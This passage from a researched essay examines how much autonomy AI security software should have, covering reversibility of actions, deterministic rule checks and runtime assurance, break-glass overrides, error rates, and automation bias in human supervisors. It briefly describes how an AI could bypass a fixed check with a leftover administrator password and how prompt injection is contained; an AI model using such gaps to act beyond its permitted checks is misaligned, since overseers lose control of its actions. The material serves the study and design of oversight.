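A third reply is to rely less on fast responses. *AI Can ‘Self-Create Attacks’ But Security Controls Aren’t Keeping Up* (Alspach, 2026) reports an August talk in which Rob Allen, chief product officer of the security company ThreatLocker, argued that AI can't be trusted to decide which software is safe to run. In ThreatLocker's tests, AI classified websites with 85% accuracy, and Allen said that being wrong 15% of the time about whether to run a program would be "catastrophic". Because those tests involved websites, they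 are weak evidence of how well AI recognises malicious programs. ThreatLocker also sells a competing product, which blocks every program the customer hasn't approved. Allen didn't call for a person to judge each alert, but the product does have people approve programs before an attack instead of during it.

At the same event, Sam Kumar, who runs a security services company, described an attacker who downloaded dozens of files within four minutes of getting in. The victim's security product raised its first alert after 20 minutes, when the attacker had already left. Neither a person nor an AI could have prevented the theft by responding to that alert, but tighter limits on what the stolen access could reach might have prevented it.

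Limits set in advance don't stop every attack. An intruder using a real employee's account, for example, may not need to run any unapproved software. The case for requiring human approval is weakest for suspending such an account, and a company that still wants a person to decide has to pay someone to be on duty all night.

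## The case for limited autonomy

Supporters of limited autonomy want companies to decide, for each action, whether security software can take it without supervision. A company could let a program close duplicate alerts and suspend a salesperson's account for half an hour by itself, but have it wait for a person before touching the payment system.

In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) adapt a method used for self-driving cars to specify such permissions. A car's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Their version for cyber defence has four parts, and an action must fit all of them: what the software may act on, when, how sensitive the data is, and which responses it may use. In their example, the software may disconnect a test machine during normal supervised hours, but two people must approve action against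 a service that customers use. If the software lacks current information about planned maintenance, it may only make recommendations.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and harm

Two questions are enough to sort most actions. Can somebody undo it, and how much harm does it do before they undo it?

| Action | Can it be undone? | Harm before then | Sensible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a duplicate alert | Yes | Almost none while the original stays open | Act alone |
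| Make a user sign in again | Yes | A minute's annoyance | Act alone |
| Quarantine an email | Yes | A late message | Act alone |
| Suspend an ordinary employee's account | Yes | Lost working time | Act alone, for a limited time |
| Lock an outside door against entry | Yes | Someone waits outside | Act alone, for a limited time |
| Disconnect a server that customers use | Yes | Lost sales within minutes | Ask a person |
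| Disable an administrator's account | Yes, if another administrator remains | Repairs may stop during an attack | Ask a person |
| Suspend every account in the company | Yes, slowly | All work stops | Ask two people |
| Open confidential files to a new user | The access, but not the copying | A thief may take everything | Ask a person |
| Wipe a laptop | No | Permanent loss of anything without a backup | Ask a person |
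| Lock a door against people leaving | The lock, but not an injury | Possibly deaths in a fire | Never |

The second question is necessary because undoing an action doesn't undo its consequences. A guard can quickly unlock a door, but someone behind it may already have breathed in smoke.

Both questions help to estimate *L*, the loss from a wrongful lockout in the earlier formula. *L* is often easier to estimate than the chance of an attack because it depends mainly on what an account or machine is for. A company can work that out before an incident, though many haven't. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, written for a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) points out that the same alert calls for different measures on a laptop, a backup server and a payment system, and that some companies can't say what each server does or who may switch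 it off.

Experts also disagree about whether the same action can be reversed. In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) describe a research system for stopping intruders who move between computers. They classify disconnecting a computer as irreversible and require human approval for it, while Kang and colleagues say staff can reverse it within minutes. Both can be right, because a laptop is easy to reconnect, but a database that lost its connection halfway through a thousand payments may be hard to restart. The table should therefore list each action with its target.

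*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detecting and undoing mistakes can't be enough when the harm is both irreversible and larger than an organisation can accept. The AI should have no permission to take actions that could cause such harm, or those actions should go through a separate process without AI. For example, a door controller with no command for locking exits can't lock one by mistake.

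### From proposal to action

A system with limited autonomy handles each action in five steps:

1. The AI proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "suspend account 4417 for 30 minutes", and attaches its evidence. It has no password or key that would let it act directly.
2. A small, ordinary program compares the proposal with a short list of rules. This program involves no machine learning.
3. If the rules allow the action, another trusted program carries it out, sets a time for it to end and stores instructions for reversing it.
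4. A person confirms the action or cancels it. If nobody does either, it expires.
5. If the AI or the data it depends on fails, the system stops taking new actions and returns to a state that engineers already know to be safe.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes the same division between proposing, deciding and executing for AI agents in scientific work. The division is meant to protect against prompt injection, which may mislead a language model but can't affect a program that only checks whether the requested action is on a list.

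The rules can be very simple:

- Never lock an exit.
- Never disable the last working administrator account.
- Never switch off logging.
- Block at most ten accounts in any hour.
- Never block an account for more than 30 minutes without a person's confirmation.

The last two rules limit the damage even if the AI is wrong every time. Over an eight-hour night, it could block at most 80 accounts for half an hour each, or 40 hours of lost access in total. Without these rules, one bad inference could lock out 3,000 people until morning.

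Some dangers are hard to list. Disconnecting one small server may look harmless even when every other computer uses it to look up network addresses. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system therefore first tries each containment action on a simulated copy of the network, which helps only if the copy is up to date.

A real thief can wait for a 30-minute block to expire, so the system should then ask for stronger proof of identity instead of simply restoring access. It also shouldn't let the AI renew the block on the same evidence, or a 30-minute limit could become an all-night lockout.

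Engineers can detect failures by having each component send a regular "heartbeat" signal and by rejecting implausible data, such as a sign-in dated next year. The safe state depends on the equipment. A door on an escape route should still open from the inside. Account software can go back to simple alert rules, and Vallabhaneni and colleagues include a switch that does this in under a minute. The timers that end existing blocks should run outside the AI, so that a crash doesn't leave people locked out. An attacker may try to crash the AI to stop automatic containment, so a failure should also alert a person.

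### Simplex and runtime assurance

The idea of putting a simple, trusted program in charge of a complicated one is much older than today's AI. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the *Simplex architecture* to let factories install new control software without stopping production. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a demonstration in which a computer balanced an upside-down pendulum, which falls over without constant correction. They invited the audience to put bugs into the new control software, but the bugs couldn't make the balancing worse than before because the system went back to the old software when the new software misbehaved.

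Sha explains the principle with a sorting task in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or remove any, and then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program does the job. The answer is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

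An aircraft's computer can't check whether a steering command is "correct" in this way, but it can check whether the simple controller could still recover afterwards. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight software is meant to stay within the range that a simpler backup, based on the older 747's software, can handle.

Engineers now call this family of methods *runtime assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that took control of an F-16 in May 2016 after a student pilot passed out. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the software levelled the wings and pulled up.

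The designers of that system ranked its goals as doing no harm, not interfering with the pilot, and only then preventing collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, when it could no longer prevent any collisions. The system also doesn't act if a component it relies on has failed. The same ranking of goals would suit software that suspends accounts, since a hospital that has lost a night's work to false alarms may well switch it off too.

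Later researchers have extended the method to AI. The original design needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

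Only part of this applies to security software. Engineers can use physics to calculate how far a pendulum can lean before its fall becomes unavoidable. No equation gives the number of suspended accounts at which a hospital stops working, so a cap of ten is a matter of judgement.

### What a fixed check can guarantee

A fixed check can guarantee that certain actions never happen, as long as the check itself works. Sha lists three conditions: faults in the complicated software can't corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs in time, and it works correctly despite the faults that engineers have planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) likewise limits the Simplex guarantee to cases where the backup and the switching program execute correctly. In security, the AI must also have no other way to perform the action. If an engineer once gave it an administrator's password to fix an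 urgent problem, it can use that password to bypass the check.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out mathematically which policies can be enforced by a check before each action. Roughly, the check can enforce a policy if every violation happens at a definite moment that it can recognise from the actions so far. For example, it can enforce "At most ten blocks an hour", because the eleventh block in an hour is the violation. It can't enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation could always still come later.

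Expiry times are useful because an automated check can enforce them, whereas it can't make a person review every block. Rejecting any block without an end time protects a locked-out employee almost as well as a guaranteed review would.

A limit on what the software may do is a weaker guarantee when applying it requires judgement. A program can count blocked accounts exactly, but a rule such as "never block anyone who is treating a patient" is only as reliable as the method for identifying those people. Even exact rules depend on accurate data. If a rule requires at least one administrator to keep access, and the staff list still includes an administrator who left last year, the software could obey the rule while disabling the account of the last person able to make repairs.

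A check also doesn't ensure that permitted actions are right. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that forbidden actions won't run, and they acknowledge that an authorised action can still do harm. The system could cut off access for ten innocent people every hour without breaking any of the rules above.

### Emergency override

Some access refusals need to be overridden before an analyst can review them, so many hospitals have an emergency override. Security engineers call this *break-glass* access, after the glass people break to set off a fire alarm. The user states a reason, the system alerts a supervisor as it lets the user in, and somebody checks afterwards whether the emergency was real. Kang and colleagues include break-glass records in the evidence they think a company should keep.

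An emergency override should skip the permission check but still verify the person's identity. Otherwise a thief with a stolen password could declare an emergency and get in. The override therefore needs separate proof of identity, such as a staff badge and a PIN, and it should work even when the main sign-in system is down. The AI should not be able to disable the override.

Auditing afterwards discourages employees from looking up a neighbour's records, because they could lose their jobs, but it does little to discourage outside criminals. The override should therefore open only what the emergency requires, for an hour or so. Managers also need to watch how often staff use it. If a ward uses the override 40 times a night, the ward's ordinary permissions are probably wrong, and nobody will notice a dishonest use among them.

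### A nurse's account at 3 a.m.

Suppose a nurse is working at 3:00 a.m. when the hospital's security software detects the nurse's account in use at the same time on a ward computer and on an unknown laptop in another city. The laptop is opening dozens of patient records. The software classifies the account as stolen and recommends suspending it.

The fixed check shows that the software has blocked only two accounts in the past hour, which is within the cap. But hospital rules don't allow software to cut off an account in use on a ward without a person's approval, so the check prevents the suspension, however confident the AI is. It allows a narrower action, which ends the laptop's session and blocks sign-ins from outside the hospital for 30 minutes.

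At 3:01 the thief loses access and the nurse notices nothing. An on-call analyst phones the ward, where a colleague confirms that the nurse is there and hasn't signed in from anywhere else. The analyst extends the block, and the nurse changes the password once the patients are settled. If the laptop had been the nurse's own, left running at home on a connection that made it appear to be in another city, the mistake would have done almost no harm.

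If the analyst doesn't answer, the block expires at 3:30. Anyone signing in from outside must then approve the sign-in on the nurse's phone, so the stolen password alone is no longer enough.

A thief at a computer inside the hospital is a harder case. Blocking outside sign-ins doesn't help, and the software can't tell which of two ward computers the real nurse is using. The check sends the decision to the analyst, and the thief can keep reading records for several minutes. The analyst then suspends the account, just as the nurse needs to check a patient's allergies. The nurse taps a badge, enters a separate PIN and opens that one patient's record through the emergency override. A privacy officer reviews the entry in the morning.

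The hospital has accepted a few more stolen records in exchange for a smaller risk to patients. A bank might reasonably choose the opposite, since its customers can usually wait until morning.

### Objections from both sides

People who want AI to act alone object that limits slow it down. Kaspersky's *Is it possible to build a fully autonomous SOC?* notes that requiring human approval defeats the main selling point of AI agents, their response time. Some forms of limited autonomy deserve this criticism. VentureBeat cites a breakout time of 51 seconds, yet recommends human approval before containing any high-severity incident, which is where delay does the most damage. A severe attack is a reason to act quickly, so the need for approval should depend on the harm the response could do.

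The fixed check takes very little time. In tests by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, the system produced a recommendation in a median of 6.3 seconds. Choosing the action took under 0.2 seconds, while writing an explanation for the analyst took more than half the total time. The timed steps end when the recommendation appears on the screen, so the 6.3 seconds does not include human approval, although the researchers say it does. Any real delay comes from waiting for a person to approve the recommendation.

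Limits don't always make an AI less effective. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks helped AI agents complete more tasks on a benchmark, because the checks blocked actions that would have ruined the task beyond repair. That benchmark didn't involve defending against intruders, though.

A cap can still be harmful in a large attack. If ransomware is spreading across 200 laptops, software that may disconnect only ten must leave the other 190 connected. Kang and colleagues would let a company approve exceptions in advance, so that the software may temporarily do more when there are strong signs of ransomware. But in one of their invented scenarios, software mistakes a server's bulk renaming of files for ransomware and disconnects the server. The renaming was part of an approved migration, and the disconnection takes down a customer service. They suggest requiring two independent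 signs of ransomware first. This would prevent some false alarms but slow the response somewhat, and they haven't measured either effect.

People who want more human approval have the opposite worry, that small reversible actions can add up to an outage. In another scenario from Kang and colleagues, a company's clocks drift apart after maintenance, so the one-time codes that employees use to sign in stop working. The AI mistakes the burst of failed sign-ins for an attack and cancels everyone's credentials. Each lockout would be easy to reverse. But if restoring an account takes two minutes, restoring 3,000 takes 100 hours of staff time, and the people who would do it may be locked out too.

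The main defence is to judge each action together with the ones before it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules that take into account an agent's earlier actions and information shared across the organisation. The sharing matters because a company may run several security products, and three products that can each block ten accounts an hour can block 30 between them.

Counting also treats all accounts alike, although one payroll account may matter more than 50 ordinary ones. A company can bar the AI from acting on such accounts if it knows which they are.

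An attacker who learns the cap can also use it up. Ten clumsy sign-in attempts on unimportant accounts would trigger ten blocks, and the software could then do nothing to protect the account the attacker wants. The software should therefore alert a person when it reaches the cap, at any hour.

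## How often AI security decisions are wrong

Fixed limits cap the damage from wrong decisions, but a company needs to know how often its software is wrong to set them sensibly. A single accuracy figure is a poor guide because, when attacks are rare, 99% of the requests the software refuses can be legitimate even if it judges 99% of all requests correctly.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a company's software handles a million access requests, of which 100 are hostile. It refuses 99% of the hostile requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the legitimate ones. It therefore lets one hostile request through and makes 99 correct refusals and 9,999 wrong ones, so only about 1% of its refusals are correct.

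In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of hostile requests that the software catches and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it refuses, then

share of refusals that are right = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Catching all 100 attackers instead of 99 would barely change the result, because the wrong refusals come from the other 999,900 requests. Reducing *f* makes far more difference:

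| Legitimate requests refused | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Share of refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a network that logs a million events a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even a detector that caught all 20 would have to flag no more than one in every 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

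The software in the first row is 99% accurate overall. Software that let everyone in would be useless, but it would be 99.99% accurate because it would be wrong only about the 100 attackers.

Still, a company might reasonably use software that is usually wrong when it refuses. If a delayed response cost $50,000 and a wrongful lockout $500, as in the invented example earlier, the software in the first row would prevent $4.95 million of damage and cause about $5 million of lost work, so it would almost break even. It would be well worth having if a refusal only made people sign in again, but clearly not if each refusal brought armed police.

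Software that investigates alerts is more likely to be right when it reports a threat than software that checks every request, because an earlier filter has already removed most of the harmless activity. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026), published by The Hacker News, reports that the security company Intezer examined alerts set off by its customers' own use of AI tools and classified 5.8% as genuine risks and 94.1% as noise. Such alerts are unusual, though, and the article puts them at only 0.43% of all alerts that security teams receive.

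### Investigating alerts

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an AI agent that investigates possible break-ins to cloud accounts. They all work for Amazon Web Services, which built the agent. They started from 129 patterns in the company's incident records, rebuilt the customers' systems in test accounts and repeated the attacks. A language model then produced variations with different names, places and techniques, and security engineers rejected about 15% of these as unrealistic. The result was 794 cases, of which 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as an administrator's legitimate work.

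The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, missing 14, and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the harmless cases, raising 85 false alarms. Results varied a lot by type:

| Type of case | Attacks recognised | Harmless cases dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 99.3% | 61.0% |
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Malicious files | 96.3% | 47.8% |

The agent did worst on harmless files because it had only Amazon's log of account activity, which doesn't record what programs do inside a computer. A better model wouldn't fix that, but more data might. The rows also imply about 100 false alarms, not the total of 85, which would lower the overall dismissal rate to 69%.

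Sixty percent of the benchmark's cases are attacks, so about 84% of the agent's alarms were right. That share would fall sharply on a more typical mix of alerts. If 5.8% of alerts were genuine, as in Intezer's data, and the agent's error rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 alerts it would catch 56 of the 58 genuine ones and raise about 250 false alarms, so only 18% of its alarms would be right.

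Begimher and colleagues count a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm, which they say wastes an analyst's time but does not directly harm security. This weighting is fair for an agent that only reports to an analyst, but if a company let the same agent suspend accounts, each of those 250 false alarms could lock somebody out.

The agent seems to compare well with people, but no analyst worked through the benchmark's 794 cases. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts detect 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. These figures come from security teams' ordinary records, which include a missed attack only if someone discovers it later, so analysts may miss more than estimated. Analysts also work under time pressure and with messier evidence. Every harmless case in the benchmark contains clear evidence that it is harmless, which an investigator can find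 by looking.

The 794 cases also come from only 129 patterns, so an agent that misunderstands one pattern may fail on all its variations. The agent often reached the right verdict without finding most of the evidence. Depending on the type of attack, it found 18% to 42% of the facts that engineers thought a thorough investigation should add to the original alert.

### Granting permissions

Zisad reports 98.5% accuracy for a permissions model, but on a much easier test. Zisad trained the model on 1,000 of 10,000 artificial requests to the imaginary homework system and doesn't give the number of test cases.

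The published scores suggest that the test had 200 requests. All four methods' scores are multiples of half a percent, and the model's results for each action fit a test of that size. If so, the model made three mistakes, all among the 38 requests to replace a piece of homework. With three errors in 200, the true error rate on requests like those in the test could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 4.3%, or 3,000 to 43,000 wrong decisions per million requests.

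The test also contained no misleading requests, outdated staff lists or attackers, and Zisad leaves prompt injection to future work. The result shows that a small language model can learn seven clear rules from examples, but it is little help in estimating how often such a model would be wrong about who may open a company's payroll.

### Matching faces

Face verification has much better data, because NIST continually tests developers' software on large collections of real photographs. The best algorithms wrongly reject well under 1% of genuine pairs of visa or border photographs, at thresholds that would accept about one stranger in a million. Frontex allows a working gate far higher error rates, at 5% for false rejections and 0.1% for false acceptances. But NIST compares stored images, while a gate also has to handle sunlight, hats and tired children.

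Error rates also differ widely between groups of people, which averages don't show. For NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. For many algorithms, the rate at which the software wrongly matched photographs of two different people varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between groups. In photographs from immigration applications, this false match rate was highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. It was usually higher for women than for men. Several algorithms from Chinese developers didn't have the high rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs matter. The rate at which the software failed to match two photographs of the same person varied much less between groups, usually by a factor of under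 three.

If false accept rates differ a hundredfold between groups, a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000 from the group with the lowest rate accepts one in 100 from the group with the highest. At a passport gate, these false accepts make stolen passports from the second group easier to use, since a thief would pick the passport of someone of similar age, sex and origin.

In a shop that searches for known shoplifters, the same mistake is a false reject, because the person wrongly matched is an innocent customer. The mistake also becomes more common when each customer is compared with more photographs. If the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, and the shop compares each customer with 1,000 photographs, about 1% of innocent customers will match somebody. In a shop with 10,000 visitors a week, that is about 100 people, probably far more than the listed shoplifters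 who come in.

### The survey behind a headline

In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells software for restricting connections inside a network, 35% of respondents said that AI had made a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). The survey is very probably the report behind *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* (Cawley, 2026), which warned TechRadar's readers in October against handing over full control of their systems yet. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) had described the survey a week earlier.

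The 35% is the share of respondents who reported at least one risky recommendation, not the share of recommendations that were risky. It therefore depends on how many recommendations the software makes. If each organisation's AI made 1,000 a year and staff noticed every bad one, an error rate of only about 1 in 2,300 would produce a 35% share. With ten recommendations a year, the rate would have to be about 1 in 24. The survey doesn't count recommendations, so its result is compatible with either rate. It also asked about companies' AI in general, so some of the bad advice may have come from software unrelated to security.

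Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, asked 536 IT and security professionals specifically about security tools. About two-thirds said that AI guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. More organisations now use these tools, and for more important work, so they have more opportunities to see them fail, and the rise needn't mean that the tools got worse. Like Illumio's survey, this one shows that many teams encounter errors, but it doesn't measure what share of AI decisions are wrong.

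### Harm from each kind of error

On January 22, 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student in the cafeteria and then himself. The school's Omnilert gun detection software didn't detect his gun. District officials said the gun was too far from the camera for the software to recognise it, and that the software did raise an alert later, when armed police arrived. This error came as much from the camera's position as from the software, so a laboratory test on clear pictures of guns wouldn't have revealed it.

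The software might not have saved the victim even if it had worked, because someone would still have had to respond within seconds. A missed threat does the most harm when people rely on the system and drop other precautions.

Successes are equally hard to turn into a rate. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) contrasts a district where AI identified six real firearms with another where it mistook a bag of chips for a weapon, as at Kenwood. The six detections are valuable, but they don't show how many guns the cameras missed or how many false alarms staff handled.

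The best-documented errors in shops are those the US Federal Trade Commission described in its December 2023 complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of theft. According to the commission, the software produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families or called the police. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The commission also said that false matches were more likely in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a five-year ban on using face recognition for security.

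A correct match can also lead to a wrong decision. In 2025, the BBC reported that two Home Bargains shops in Manchester had thrown out a woman after a face recognition system correctly matched her to its list of suspects. Somebody had listed her for stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls, which she had paid for. More accurate face matching would not have prevented the mistake, because the error was in the list.

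In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google's software had flagged the photographs as child abuse. Google closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

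Security software can wrongly stop a program that everybody at a company depends on. LevelBlue, which monitors other companies' networks, reports that one customer's SentinelOne security software misclassified a business automation program as malware and shut it down without human approval. The program had been running on the customer's server for months. The next morning, the customer complained that it was a critical part of the business and should never be stopped.

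### One fault, many places

Two systems with the same low average error rate can have very different effects, depending on whether their errors happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have staff who wrongly refuse 1% of requests for patient records. Every day, a few doctors at each hospital are refused, but they can usually ask somebody else. Suppose instead that all 1,000 hospitals use the same software, which makes no mistakes for 99 days and refuses everybody on the hundredth. The average error rate is still 1%, but on that day doctors can't get the records through a colleague or a neighbouring hospital, because they are refused too.

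Unlike people, copies of the same software repeat the same mistakes. The Federal Trade Commission said that Rite Aid's system raised more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle, all matching customers to a single photograph. The person in the photograph couldn't have been in all those places, but staff at each shop saw only their own shop's alerts.

Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If a gate refuses 1% of legitimate attempts, every employee might occasionally have to try again, or one employee in 100 might be refused every time. An employee whose face has changed since the reference photograph was taken is likely to be refused every time. Trying another gate won't help if it uses the same software and photograph.

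One bad input can have the same effect as a bad model. In April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had mistakenly logged some customers' sign-in tokens, and cancelled the tokens as a precaution. This triggered false warnings that those users' accounts might be compromised. Organisations that automatically block high-risk accounts then locked out their own staff.

The largest example of a repeated fault in security software was a CrowdStrike update on July 19, 2024, which did not involve an AI decision. CrowdStrike sent its customers a new configuration file for detecting attacks. The file used a 21st input value, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had checked the file before release, but a bug in the checking program let it pass. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million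 computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks around the world had to stop or reduce their work.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to repair them by hand, sometimes over several days. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages, and a company could similarly try a new model or threshold on 1% of accounts first.

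### What would settle the comparison with people

Finding out whether people or software make fewer mistakes requires giving both the same cases to decide. *Beyond the Hype* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, compared security analysts with and without an AI investigation tool on simulated attacks. That design can show whether the tool helps analysts, but not whether it could replace them. Testing that would also require the AI to investigate cases alone.

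The comparison should also count the alerts that people never examine. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 55% of alerts were not investigated, though the survey comes from Dropzone AI, which sells software to investigate alerts. If analysts catch 85–90% of the attacks in the alerts they investigate, and they investigate a random 45% of alerts, they catch about 40% of all attacks. With Kohgadai's average of 28% uninvestigated, the same calculation gives 61–65%. Both calculations assume that analysts choose alerts at random, and real analysts choose better than that. The human side of the comparison is therefore at least as uncertain as the AI side.

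A convincing trial would record the AI's decisions on live requests without acting on them, while human analysts made the real decisions as usual. Investigators who had seen neither decision would then determine the correct one for every disagreement and for a random sample of agreements, since the AI and the analysts could both be wrong. The sample would rarely include an attack that both had missed. If one in a million accepted requests were hostile, a random check of 1,000 would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one. Security staff would therefore also need to plant realistic attacks without telling the analysts.

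The trial would have to be large. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% of attacks would take about 300 planted attacks without a miss, and showing that it wrongly refuses fewer than 0.01% of legitimate requests would take about 30,000 requests without an error. SIR-Bench had enough attacks to test the 1% threshold, if its variations count as independent, but its 319 harmless cases were too few to test the 0.01% threshold.

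In Bromiley's survey, 41% of respondents said they run AI analyses in parallel with traditional systems, which would let them compare verdicts on the same events. But only 25% track the share of real threats that the AI catches, and 17% track its false-positive rate. Many more (45%) track the time and money it saves, but those savings can be large even when the software is missing attacks.

Anyone who tracks these errors should also record how much harm each one caused, how long it lasted and whether many occurred together. Two systems with the same error rates could do very different amounts of harm if one locks out ten people for five minutes each week and the other locks out an entire hospital for a morning once a year.

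## Whether human supervisors catch the errors

Human approval and human monitoring both rely on a person noticing a wrong decision in time to reduce the harm. In a Microsoft experiment, analysts were much more likely to miss an attack when software had already labeled it harmless. At Kenwood High School, people noticed the software's error within two minutes, but armed police still came.

### Automation bias and rare errors

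*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and to ignore or not look for evidence against it. It can lead someone to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a threat because the software raised no alarm. Clapton (2024), in *When Computer Says No*, gives the example of Britain's Post Office scandal, in which more than 900 people who ran local branches were wrongly prosecuted because the authorities trusted a faulty computer system. Bias may not be the whole explanation, since managers have also been accused of a cover-up.

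Relying on a computer is often reasonable. If the software is right 199 times in 200, a supervisor who always agrees with it will be right just as often. A supervisor who checks every case carefully will find an error in only one check out of 200, on average, and will get very little practice at recognising errors.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants that researchers still cite as the origin of the argument. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. She also warned, as the security agencies do now, that operators lose skills they rarely use. And when a computer decides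 faster than a person can think, as when security software suspends accounts within seconds, the analyst watching it can't check each step, only whether the result seems acceptable.

Rarity makes people more likely to miss things, even when no machine is advising them. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, as a baggage screener looks for knives. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore County's school staff needed the police, so the people who are good at cancelling false alarms might also cancel a real alarm.

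### Microsoft's phishing experiment

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how security analysts deal with an AI agent's mistakes. The agent examines emails that employees have reported as suspicious and decides which are malicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

The experiment involved 167 analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 real emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, lists of links and cleaned attachments. Most earned $35, and the fastest and most accurate earned up to $85. A correctly identified malicious email was worth four points and a harmless one a single point. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

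- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it had called malicious at the front. Bono also told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

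The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To fake a missed attack, Bono changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation like those the agent gave for harmless emails. Each analyst's 25 emails included one planted miss and one planted false alarm.

The table shows how often analysts got each type of email wrong:

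| Type of email | With the agent's verdict | Without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, but the agent called it safe | 46% | 17% | Yes |
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | 54% | 48% | No |
| Malicious, and the agent was right | 12% | 18% | No |
| Harmless, and the agent was right | 14% | 35% | Yes |

Seeing a wrong "safe" verdict made analysts almost three times as likely to miss an attack. But trusting "safe" verdicts also led them to wrongly flag far fewer harmless emails. Each analyst's queue had 19 correct "safe" verdicts and one wrong one, so on average the verdicts prevented about four false alarms and caused 0.3 missed attacks per queue. Trusting them therefore did more harm than good only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. In a real company it often is, since a false alarm may waste a few minutes and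 a successful phishing email can give away an account. In the experiment, though, a malicious email was worth only four times as much as a harmless one, so the analysts had a good reason to trust the agent.

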